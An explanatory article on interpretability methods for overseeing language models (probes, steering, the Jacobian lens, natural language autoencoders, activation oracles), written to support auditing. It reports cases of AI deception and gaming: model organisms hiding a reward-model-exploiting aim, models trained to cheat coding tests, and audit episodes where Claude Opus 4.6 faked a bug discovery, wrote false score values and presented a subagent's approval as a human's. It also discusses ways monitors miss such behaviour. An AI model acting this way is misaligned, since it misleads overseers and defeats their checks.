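# What interpretability lets overseers verify about a model's internals

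## What does it mean to verify something about a model's internals?

Interpretability is machine-learning research that tries to work out what the numbers inside a trained neural network mean. Most of it now concerns large language models, the systems behind Claude and ChatGPT, which write text by predicting one small piece at a time. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, called weights, until its predictions are good, so no programmer writes the rules the model follows. The finished model consists of those weights and a fairly short recipe for multiplying and adding them.

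A developer can copy every weight in a model and record every intermediate result it computes between a question and its answer, and still not know what a particular number represents. Researchers at Anthropic ran into this problem when they studied single neurons, the individual units whose values rise and fall with the input. In May 2024, TIME quoted their remark that one neuron might fire on semicolons in computer code, references to burritos and discussion of the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers can read such a neuron's value to many decimal places and learn almost nothing from it.

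Verifying something about a model's internals is a practical problem for an overseer, meaning anyone responsible for checking the model, whether the developer's safety staff, an outside auditor or a regulator. An overseer with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the overseer read, and usually alter, the weights and the intermediate results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) divides auditing tools into these two categories. Writing the first words of the model's answer and watching how it continues counts as black-box because the auditor works only with text, while adding numbers to an intermediate result is white-box.

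To verify a claim about a model's internals, an overseer needs both access to them and an observation that would probably have been different if the claim were false. How hard it is to get such an observation depends greatly on the claim.

### What there is to read

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each token position, the model keeps a long list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 Anthropic paper, likens this arrangement to a shared memory. At the first layer, the list holds little more than the identity of the token at that position. Later layers add what the model works out along the way. At the last layer, multiplying the list by a fixed table,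 the unembedding matrix, gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the next token comes from those scores.

An activation is the list of numbers a model computes at one layer for one token position. A model with 60 layers produces 60,000 activations for a 1,000-token prompt, each with thousands of entries.

An activation is a list of numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with one dimension per number. Most of their methods assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, which they call a feature. In a toy example from a lay guide on the blog Astral Codex Ten, neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Unlike this example, real models hold more features than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for only thousands of exactly perpendicular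 directions, but for vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. The small overlaps between these directions do little harm as long as few features are active at once.

The drawback is that many different sums of features now give the same activation, so a method needs an extra rule for choosing one, such as using as few features as possible. This ambiguity matters in practice. According to Astral Codex Ten, by 2024 and 2025 teams that mapped the same model were reporting different maps.

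### Four kinds of claim

Take one concept, "this is a test". Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in ordinary use, and a model that recognises the test may not. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, recount a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because it remarked so often on being tested. An overseer might want to establish any of the following, in rising order of difficulty:

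1. The model represents "this is a test" here, at this layer and position, on this input.
2. The model uses that representation, so that its output depends on it.
3. The model is disposed to use it across some stated range of inputs.
4. The model has no such representation.

Evidence of presence usually comes from a probe, a small classifier that detects one chosen concept in activations. Heidari and colleagues built theirs from 16 pairs of prompts that differ only in framing, such as "You are talking to a real user:" against "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". At each layer they took the activation at the last token, *a*, subtracted the evaluator version from the user version, and averaged:

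*v* = (1/16) Σ [*a*(user prompt) − *a*(evaluator prompt)]

The probe is *v* scaled to length 1. A new prompt's score is the projection of its activation onto *v*, with low scores meaning "test" and high scores meaning "ordinary use". The method was tested on six openly available models, using prompts from a benchmark called MASK to represent tests and real user conversations to represent ordinary use. AUROC, the measure used, is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen ordinary prompt above a randomly chosen test prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probe scored above 0.7 at the best layer of every model, and a control with random directions indicated that an arbitrary direction would not do as well.

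That is decent evidence that something separates the two sets of prompts. It is less certain that the difference is "this is a test", because benchmark questions also look different from chat. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, found on one small model that such probes may respond to the layout of a prompt, and warned that monitoring built on them can create false confidence. Researchers can address this by varying format and context independently. Devbunova recovered a genuine context signal that way, according to Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*. Heidari and colleagues matched their 16 training pairs for style, length and topic, which protects the direction from these confounds, but they acknowledge that the prompts they scored it on differ in all three.

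A claim of presence also applies only to the location that was probed. In Nemotron, the largest of the six models, the last-token probe reached about 0.8 in the earliest layers and stayed near chance in later layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged over all the tokens instead, the probe could also separate tests from ordinary use in the middle layers.

Finding information with a probe doesn't show that the model uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of a small network in which a probe finds information that, by construction, has no effect on the output. The same concern arose with Othello-GPT, a model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A probe could recover the state of the board from its activations, but *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) points out that the probe might have worked out the board from information that the model doesn't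 use. Researchers can test this by intervening on the activation, changing the part that the probe reads as a black piece so that it reads as white, and checking whether the predicted moves change to suit the altered board.

For a single direction the two standard interventions are steering, which adds the direction to an activation, and ablation, which removes it. With *v* at length 1, they are

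steering: *a* → *a* + α*m**v*

ablation: *a* → *a* − (*a*·*v*)*v*

where *m* is the typical length of an activation at that layer and α sets the strength. Heidari and colleagues steered four of their models with α between −1 and 1, and had another model grade how far each answer showed awareness of being tested, from 0 to 3. Unsteered, the models scored close to zero. Pushed towards "test", Qwen3-8B gained about 1.5 points at its most responsive layer, Olmo3-7B about 0.7 and Olmo3-32B about 0.2, while Qwen3-32B responded irregularly and often returned nothing at all. At full strength the added vector is about as long as the activation it joins, so some breakage is to be expected, and a comparison with a random push belongs in any such test.

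Successful steering still falls short of use. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that it identifies a control handle: adding the direction changes the output, but the model's ordinary computation may never go through it. Ablation comes closer, since it takes away something that was there already. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, researchers removed representations of "fake" and "fictional" during safety tests, and this could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. The result is hard to explain if those representations were idle. (The reverse inference is weaker. If ablation changes nothing, another pathway may have done the same job.)

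Even then, the overseer knows only what happens on average over some prompts. Whether the representation caused a particular answer is a further, counterfactual question. Rerunning the prompt with the direction removed may not settle it, because the removal also disturbs other features that overlap with the direction, and the result depends on what one holds fixed.

Philosophers have a stricter notion of "represents" that includes some of this. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria: an activation pattern carries information about a property, the system uses that information to perform a task, and the pattern can in principle be wrong. By these criteria, a model that represents "this is a test" should sometimes mistake a genuine user for a tester and then behave as it does in tests. *Representation in large language models*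 (2025) rejects the requirement of possible error and objects that tying representation to one task makes claims about it much less general. Joshi and colleagues would conclude from a successful probe only that a concept is "decodable" at a layer. A claim that a concept is present is therefore safest when it means only that the information can be decoded.

The objection about generality applies directly to dispositions. Overseers usually want to know what a model will tend to do next month, with users who phrase things in their own way, rather than what it did in one transcript. Findings about internals have a poor record under such changes. Joshi and colleagues collect examples in which probes failed on new kinds of data, steering vectors lost their calibration, and edits to a model's knowledge reverted when someone paraphrased the question. So anyone who claims that a model has a disposition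 has to state the range of conditions the claim covers and support it with interventions across that range, including on inputs that weren't used to find the direction.

Heidari and colleagues' steering results, for instance, come from 1,000 prompts of a single honesty benchmark. Even on that benchmark, a prompt's probe score poorly predicted how much awareness of being tested the model expressed: the rank correlation stayed below 0.19 across all six models and every layer, and in four of the models it was no better than a random direction's. An overseer therefore can't reliably use the probe to predict when a model will talk about being tested, even though steering along the same direction can make it do so.

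Absence is the hardest of the four to verify, because a failed search is evidence only about the places and forms it covered. An overseer who had probed Nemotron's middle layers only at the last token might have concluded that those layers did not encode the difference between tests and ordinary use. Even a search of every layer and position could miss a concept that is spread over several directions, or one in a form that no linear probe detects, a possibility that Devbunova leaves open. Joshi and colleagues compare the situation to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. An overseer can support the narrower claim that a given method did not find the concept at given layers and positions, and that the same method does find it at some known rate in models that have it.

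Researchers often blur these distinctions. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as saying more than the evidence supported. They had to infer the strength of a claim from verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", so some of that gap probably comes from habitual wording. Even so, an overseer who relies on the wording could overestimate what the evidence shows.

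### A model with a known secret

To measure a method's detection rate, researchers need models whose contents they already know. Nobody knows the contents of an ordinary model, because its underlying beliefs are unobservable, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) write in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Researchers therefore build model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a particular flaw, and check whether the method finds it.

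*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, a 2025 paper by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced one of the most widely used models with a deliberately planted flaw. The flaw involves how companies train chat models. People cannot grade millions of answers, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer. They then train the chat model to score well with the reward model, so the chat model can exploit any quirk in it.

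Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the organism as a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5, made in two stages. The researchers first trained it on text that included invented documents about an academic paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which catalogued 52 biases shared by all reward models. The biases ranged from harmless ones, such as favouring recipes that include chocolate, to harmful ones, such as disfavouring advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases in its answers and to conceal this. The resulting model does what it has been taught reward models favour, whether or not that helps the user.

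Anyone who asks this model for enough recipes may notice that it adds chocolate, but the model learned to hide the aim that connects the chocolate to the missing medical advice. Because the researchers planted that aim, they can mark an auditor's answer right or wrong, and they know that an auditor who reports no hidden aim has missed one.

But a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour and found that those trained on documents describing the behaviour were easier to audit than those trained on demonstrations of it. Marks and colleagues trained their model on both, so a method's success on it could make the method look better than it is.

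### How activations became readable

Most methods for reading activations are recent, and they appear together on MAIA's *Week 6*, a reading list for an AI safety fellowship at MIT. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last, to show which tokens the model favours at that point. Sparse autoencoders, networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, produced readable features in small models in 2023 and millions of them in Claude Sonnet in 2024. Attribution graphs, from 2025, estimate how much these features contributed to one specific output. The Jacobian lens, from 2026, refines the logit lens. It lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, on average over many contexts, and it works at earlier layers, where the logit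 lens returns gibberish. Natural language autoencoders, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published in May 2026, pair a model that describes an activation in ordinary prose with another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

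## What can be read with the Jacobian lens?

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". It has to identify the animal as a spider to do this, but the word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. If an overseer applies the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to activations in the model's middle layers, the lens returns a list of words that includes "spider".

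Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens in July 2026, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. It produces a list of words, which readers can easily over-interpret if they don't know where it comes from.

### From an activation to a list of words

Reading a middle layer takes an estimate of what the remaining layers will do with the activation. Gurnee and colleagues get this estimate from the way small changes spread. Suppose they raise one number in the activation *h*, at some middle layer and token position *t*, by a tiny amount. The change passes through the later layers and alters the final activation *f* at the same position. It also alters *f* at later positions, because the model draws on earlier positions when it processes later ones. For tiny changes the effect is proportional to the cause, and the Jacobian is the table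 of these proportions:

∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

The Jacobian has a row for each number in the final activation and a column for each number in the middle one. If an entry is 0.2, raising that middle number by 0.01 raises that final number by 0.002.

The table differs from one prompt to the next. Gurnee and colleagues computed it on 1,000 passages of 128 tokens each, drawn from text much like a model's training data, and took the average:

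*J* = average of ∂*f*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*) over passages, positions *t* and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

This gives one fixed square matrix per layer, which they have to compute only once per model. To read an activation, an overseer multiplies it by *J*, which estimates what the activation contributes to the final layer. The remaining steps copy what the model does with its own final activation. A normalisation step rescales the result, the unembedding matrix *W* turns it into a score for every token, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

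reading = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Sorting the tokens by score gives the list. (For Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues actually measured effects on the last layer but one, because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.)

Averaging the Jacobian over many passages separates words the model could say from words it is about to say. On the spider prompt, pushing the activation towards "spider" raises the score of "8", because the prompt asks about legs. In a story about an attic, the same push might raise "web" or "crawled". These effects depend on the passage, so they mostly disappear in an average over a thousand unrelated passages. The tendency to say "spider" remains because it recurs wherever there is occasion to mention the animal. A Jacobian taken from the spider prompt alone would mix the two kinds of effect.

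Gurnee and colleagues also showed that a J-lens direction can make a word available to the model without making the model say it immediately. They told Sonnet 4.5 that they might have planted a thought in its activations and asked it to name any thought it detected. While the model read the question, they added the J-lens direction for "lightning". The model produced the word only when it reached the point in its reply where the name of the thought belonged. Across 100 concepts, the model named the planted one in most trials.

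### Comparison with older lenses

The logit lens omits *J*, which does little harm in late layers and more in earlier ones. The tuned lens, another predecessor, fits a correction for each layer, but researchers train that correction to predict the model's final output as closely as possible, so it tends to miss the intermediate steps an overseer would like to see.

In one of Gurnee and colleagues' prompts, the model has to arrive at "Mars" before it can answer "red". They number layers from 0 to 100, as percentages of the model's depth. The J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also showed "Mars" and "red", but below layer 58 it returned fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards.

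The researchers then compared the lenses on six sets of prompts whose intermediate concepts were known in advance. The J-lens recovered the concepts best on all six, though it beat the logit lens only modestly on two. On the multi-step factual prompts, ablating the J-lens direction for the intermediate concept also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' directions. All the intermediate concepts were single-token words. The comparison is still fair, since all three lenses depend on the same vocabulary, but it doesn't show how often the J-lens would find an arbitrary concept.

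Claude's weights are not public, so outsiders have to try the method on other models. Anthropic made this easier by releasing its code and, according to its article *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a demo on openly available models. *J-Space* (2026), a community article on the Hugging Face website, applied both lenses to Google's Gemma 3 4B, a small model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list from layer 22 to 24, before words for body parts took over. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" became visible only after layer 26. This result comes from a single, favourable prompt. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of invited comments, also includes Neel Nanda's independent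 replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model. Nanda leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind.

### The J-space

The J-lens gives every token in the vocabulary its own direction, which makes more directions than an activation has numbers. As with features, many different sums then give the same activation, so Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few directions at a time, with no negative amounts:

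*h* ≈ *c*₁*v*₁ + *c*₂*v*₂ + … + *cₖvₖ*, with every *c* ≥ 0 and *k* usually at most 25

The J-space is the set of activations that such short sums can produce exactly, not a region of the network or a group of neurons. Any activation splits into the nearest point in the J-space and a remainder. An algorithm that picks directions one at a time approximates this split.

Gurnee and colleagues got the figure of 25 by adding directions until the next one improved the reconstruction no more than a random direction would. In the middle layers, this typically happened at around 25. Even then, the J-space part accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in activations beyond what random directions achieved, which matters for how much of a model the lens can cover.

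The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache objected to the idea that a model holds 25 concepts at once, because the method extracts concepts as output tokens and several tokens may describe one object or scene. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by having the model read lists of 80 words. When the words were unrelated, the lens showed only about six of those already read across all the middle layers combined, and one or two at any single layer. When the words belonged to one category, nearly all 80 appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet reached. Dehaene and colleagues conclude that the J-space contains many tokens but only a few coherent ideas.

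After the single word "shark", the lens's readings included "whale", "fish" and "submarine". An overseer who sees "whale" in a reading may therefore learn only that the model is processing something to do with the sea. A group of related words is better evidence of what the model is processing than any one of them.

### Does the model use what the lens finds?

A reading by itself supports only a claim of presence. To find out whether the model uses what the lens reads, Gurnee and colleagues swapped concepts. They asked Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer the J-lens showed "Soccer", and the model duly said soccer. They then measured how much of the activation lay along the "Soccer" direction *v*₁ and the "Rugby" direction *v*₂, and exchanged the two amounts, *c*₁ and *c*₂:

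*h* → *h* + (*c*₁ − *c*₂)(*v*₂ − *v*₁)

Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays as it was. After the swap, the model said it had thought of rugby.

This shows that the J-lens direction can control the report. But the model might also represent soccer in other ways that would control the report just as well. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built a vector for each concept without using the lens. For soccer, they recorded the activation just before the model answered "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. Then they split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance.

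They repeated the swaps with each part separately, scaled to the same size so that the larger part had no advantage. Swapping the J-space part put the target among the model's top five outputs on 59% of trials. Swapping the remainder, which held about 93% of the variance, did so on 5%.

Even that 5% might pass through the J-space, if later layers used the remainder to work out the concept again. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the remainder again while holding the relevant J-lens amounts at their values from an undisturbed run, at every layer and position. The remainder's effect fell to zero.

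This result is somewhat circular, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge. They built the lens from effects on the model's output, so the directions it picks out should influence that output. They also used 90 two-step questions like the one about the spider for a harder test, which was whether the J-space matters for concepts that the model uses but never outputs. They built the vector for the unstated step without the lens and counted how often swapping that concept for another made the model give the answer that fitted the new one.

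| What they swapped | Naming a concept: target in top five | Two-step question: answer changes to fit |
|---|---|---|
| J-lens directions themselves | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of a separately built vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space clamped | 0% | 6% |

The remainder has more influence here, but most of that influence disappears under the clamp. Gurnee and colleagues also found that swapping the intermediate took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the "spider" direction contains a trace of "8" and swapping it for "ant" brings in some "6" directly. If that were so, both swaps should work at the same depth.

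Swaps work better for some concepts than for others. A further test used each concept in four different questions, so replacing France with China should change the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. The model gave the answer that fit the new concept on 76 of 192 trials, and on 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap. At normal strength, 42 of the 48 swaps between countries succeeded, but none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps failed most often when the original concept was already weak in the lens. The experiment can't show whether the model handles small numbers outside the J-space or represents them in directions that don't match the J-lens directions for number words. Evidence that a model uses its J-lens representation of countries therefore gives an overseer little reason to think it does the same for numbers.

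### Two models with planted flaws

Gurnee and colleagues tried the lens on two model organisms. One, which MacDiarmid and colleagues had built, learned to cheat on programming tasks, for instance by getting code past its tests without solving the problem. Its training left four versions to compare:

1. a baseline that had no training related to cheating;
2. a version that had read invented documents describing ways to cheat;
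3. the same model after reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat and began to misbehave more widely;
4. the same model after safety training, which fixed its behaviour in chat but not in longer coding tasks.

Gurnee and colleagues gave each version 40 ordinary coding prompts. In half of them, the user asked for a function for their own system, and in the other half, the user included a test that the code had to pass. The researchers counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" reached the top ten in the middle layers. They checked three places: just before the reply, at the word "I" when they forced the reply to begin with it, and over the model's own first 20 tokens.

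The signal was strongest at the forced "I", where the baseline showed essentially none of these words and the other three versions showed them on both kinds of prompt. One prompt asked for code to check credit card numbers, a routine exercise with no test to cheat on. The baseline's reading contained "code", "request" and "prompt", while the other versions' readings were full of "fake", "secretly" and "deliberately". No version gave a signal on prompts unrelated to coding.

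The words were already common in version 2, before any reinforcement learning. Coding practice strengthened them, and safety training weakened them without removing them. Their early appearance makes the result harder to interpret, because a model that has read a lot about cheating may represent "fake" and "trick" when it starts to write code, whether or not it is inclined to cheat. Gurnee and colleagues showed elsewhere that training a model to reflect on ethics when someone interrupts it puts words like "ethical" into its readings even when nobody interrupts it. The test also involved only reading, with no ablation to establish whether the model's code depended on these words. The result therefore supports the claim that the words were present, but gives only grounds to suspect that the model was inclined to cheat.

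The other model organism, from Marks and colleagues, secretly exploits the biases of reward models. Gurnee and colleagues compared it with a version that lacked this hidden aim. They used neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts that touched on one of the biases ("Give me a recipe for banana bread") and prompts that asked about the model itself ("Tell me about yourself"). At the start of each reply, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the lens's top 25 words in the middle layers.

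Both words appeared in the trained model's readings on all three kinds of prompt, most often where a bias was relevant, but never in the comparison model's readings. Neither word appeared when Gurnee and colleagues applied the logit lens to the trained model at the same positions.

The two lenses read the same activations, but only the Jacobian lens revealed the hidden aim at those positions. An overseer with only the logit lens could have recorded every activation value without detecting it there. A model's activations may likewise contain things that no current instrument can read.

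The J-lens surfaced "reward" and "bias", but these two words don't establish that the model is trying to please a reward model, let alone that it is hiding this. They appeared among words like "ai", "chat", "assistant" and "bot", which one would expect at the start of any assistant's reply. The researchers knew which two words to look for and had a clean version of the model for comparison. An auditor without these advantages might still wonder why "reward" comes up in a multiplication problem, and that would be a good reason to investigate.

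### Readings from a real audit

Anthropic also used the lens while auditing Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. In one case, the model failed to find a software bug, so it decided to insert one and report it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model made this decision and "fake" at the verb "add", before the model had written any word suggesting deception. In another case, the model was asked to improve a system's performance score and instead edited the score file. The lens showed "realistic" in the sentence where the model decided on the edit and "manipulation" as the model typed the false values. Anthropic takes "realistic" to reflect an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

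Gurnee and colleagues describe two more cases. In one, a tool returned a wrong result and the model substituted the right one without saying so. "Secret" appeared in the lens readings just after the wrong output. In the other, the model got a subagent to approve its own action and then presented the approval as a human's, and the readings contained "fake" and "fraud".

These cases are persuasive because the words appear at the right moments. But the transcripts already show misconduct, and a word like "fake" could describe the data the model is producing as well as its attitude to producing it. Intervention can help resolve this ambiguity, as in the safety tests, where removing "fake" and "fictional" brought out malicious behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues report no similar intervention for the four Opus 4.6 cases. For now, the lens looks most useful for deciding which transcripts a person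 should review. It is well suited to this because each reading takes only one matrix multiplication per layer.

### What the lens misses

The lens can name only concepts that have a single token. "Blackmail" shows up as the fragment "black", and "prompt injection" as two words that the reader has to combine. *J-Space* adds that words with several meanings are ambiguous in a reading. Gurnee and colleagues have tried an extension called the template lens, which derives a direction for a longer word from activations recorded just before the model would say it. The template lens works about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while the J-lens gets sharply worse as words get longer. However, the template lens sometimes jumps ahead to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and someone has to choose its vocabulary beforehand.

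A Jacobian lens reading doesn't record how concepts relate to each other. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect because it is common knowledge that spiders have eight legs. But if a reading contains "threat", "shutdown" and "executive", the overseer can't tell from the list who is threatening whom.

At some positions the top words make no sense. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether these words are noise from the averaging, reflect concepts without a one-token name, or reflect content that people fail to recognise. They haven't measured how often this happens.

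The readings also depend on the layer. In roughly the first third of the model they contain almost nothing meaningful, and in the last few layers they mostly show the next token. The early gap could be a fault of the lens, since an average over so many later layers may be a poor approximation, but there is some evidence that the boundary is real. Gurnee and colleagues blended the inputs for two country names and tracked the resulting activations without using the lens. In early layers the activations reflected the proportions of the blend. From about layer 38, where the lens readings become meaningful, the activations settled close to one country or the other. The earlier layers could still hold content in a form the lens can't read.

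Even in the right layers, an overseer who reads only one token can easily miss content that appears at another. Dehaene and Naccache had suggested testing whether two contents interfere with each other. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues had the model copy a sentence while concentrating on citrus fruits and working out 3² − 2. Both the fruit and the answer appeared in the readings, but rarely at the same token.

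Much of a model's computation bypasses the J-space, which is the most important limit for oversight. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readings for both tasks, so its presence did not show which outputs depended on it.

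A model can also use information that doesn't appear in the lens's readings. For example, the model can continue a text while breaking its lines at a consistent width, which requires it to track how many characters each line contains. The lens showed no numbers while the model did this. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the reply.

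The paper describes computations that don't use the J-space as "automatic", and it offers no way to predict which tasks will be automatic. It warns that misbehaviour reinforced often enough in training might also become automatic, so it does not claim that monitoring the J-space would be enough to catch it.

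## What do written descriptions of activations reveal, and how often are they wrong?

A Jacobian lens reading is a list of words, so it can't show relations such as who is threatening whom. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) can express these relations because it describes an activation in full sentences. However, those sentences can be false, and the false ones are as fluent as the true ones.

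### From an activation to a paragraph and back

An NLA consists of two language models, which both start as copies of the target, the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text. It gets a fixed prompt that asks it to describe a vector. Researchers replace the numbers that would normally stand for one word in the prompt with the activation, multiplied by a constant. The verbalizer then writes four or five short snippets, one token at a time.

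The second model, the reconstructor, estimates the original activation from the description. It keeps only the target's layers up to the one that the activation came from. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear adjustment converts its own activation at the last token into the estimate. The reconstructor isn't given the text that the target was processing, so whatever it gets right about a particular activation must come from the description.

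Training makes this guess as close as possible to the original. If *h* is the activation, *z* the description and AR the reconstructor, then

loss = average of ‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale every activation to length 1 first, so only its direction counts. They report the result as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing *h̄* every time gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

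An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when used as a verbalizer, because it has never received an activation in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began training with a warm start. They cut passages off at random points, recorded the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to there. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4.

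The summaries were not neutral, because the prompt asked Opus to list the features a language model would use to predict what comes next and to focus on what the model must be "thinking about". Opus saw only the text, so the verbalizer first learned to write Opus's guesses about another model's thoughts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases.

In the next stage, reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer more when the reconstructor's output is closer to the original activation, so the verbalizer gradually writes descriptions that allow more accurate reconstruction. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps training on the new descriptions. In the Claude models, this stage raised the FVE to between 0.6 and 0.8.

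NLAs take a lot of compute to train and run. Training one for Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, from 0.38 to 0.71 took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. A trained NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, so it is impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

### What keeps the text readable

The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true or written in English. Any string scores well if the reconstructor can recover the activation from it, including a private code or a verbatim copy of the input. In some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as the FVE rose.

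The warm start and a penalty during reinforcement learning both help to prevent this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes the penalty as a measure of how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved since the warm start. The verbalizer loses more reward the further they move, so it keeps roughly the style it learned from Claude's summaries.

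It may keep much of their content too. Zhang and Turner (2026), in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, changed the summaries and trained NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba. The NLAs were somewhat robust to irrelevant statements in the summaries. But one that started from entirely implausible statements reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as the others, even though 99.3% of what it wrote was implausible. An overseer therefore can't infer from a high FVE that the text is even sensible.

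The text could also look like English and still carry a code, for instance in the choice or order of words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing descriptions, shuffling their snippets or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. If the reconstructor relied on a code, these changes should break it and the FVE should fall sharply. The FVE fell only a little, and the gap between original and altered descriptions did not widen during training. Removing contradictions or compressing the text to a few sentences lowered the FVE substantially, but those changes also remove content.

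*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) reports a similar result with the NLA that Anthropic released for Qwen2.5-7B. Having another model reword a description did only 2.1% as much damage as replacing it with the description of a different conversation.

Copying the input is harder to rule out. Descriptions sometimes quote whole sentences from it, though they are too short to reproduce the long passages used in training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a variant that reads activations from 12 neighbouring tokens. Its descriptions contained runs of text copied from the input that averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA. They also trained a reconstructor on only the last 12 tokens of the input, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. A text can therefore support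 a fairly good reconstruction without giving the overseer any information beyond what is already in the transcript.

### Activation oracles

The main alternative is to train a model to answer questions about activations. Karvonen and colleagues call such models activation oracles. An overseer gives the oracle an activation and asks, for instance, "What language is this text in?"

Researchers train an oracle on questions with known answers. In one dataset, they give an assistant an instruction, such as to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics, and ask the oracle what the assistant's next reply will involve. They can write such examples only when they already know what the activation should contain. Nobody has a large set of activations labelled with a production model's real hidden aims, so the oracle has to generalise beyond its training data to answer the questions that matter most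 to an overseer.

An NLA needs no labels and no question, which is useful when the overseer doesn't yet know what to ask. An oracle does need a question, and it can use the question's content to construct a plausible answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle they had trained about an exchange on bypassing electronic locks, it produced an unfounded rationale about how memorable a brand name was. Simple rewordings of a question changed their oracles' scores by up to 10%.

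Independent tests have also gone badly. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an oracle tried to predict whether a model would answer A or B from its activations just before it answered. The oracle did barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.55. When the researchers asked it for the answer to an arithmetic problem the model was about to solve, it made up numbers regardless of the problem.

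Oracles do extract some information from activations. When the task was to name neighbouring tokens in a model's written reasoning, the oracle in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* scored 0.38 for the next token and 0.45 for the previous one, where 1 is perfect. An ordinary language model given the same tokens scored 0.30 and 0.20. The researchers also tried the oracle on Chinese models that lie about politically sensitive topics, but couldn't interpret the results because the oracle was itself built from Qwen and already contained the censored facts. They attribute the oracle's problems to current training data and methods, and remain optimistic about the general approach.

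NLAs have the same problem with prior knowledge because the verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. When a description contains a fact the target knows, that fact may have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights.

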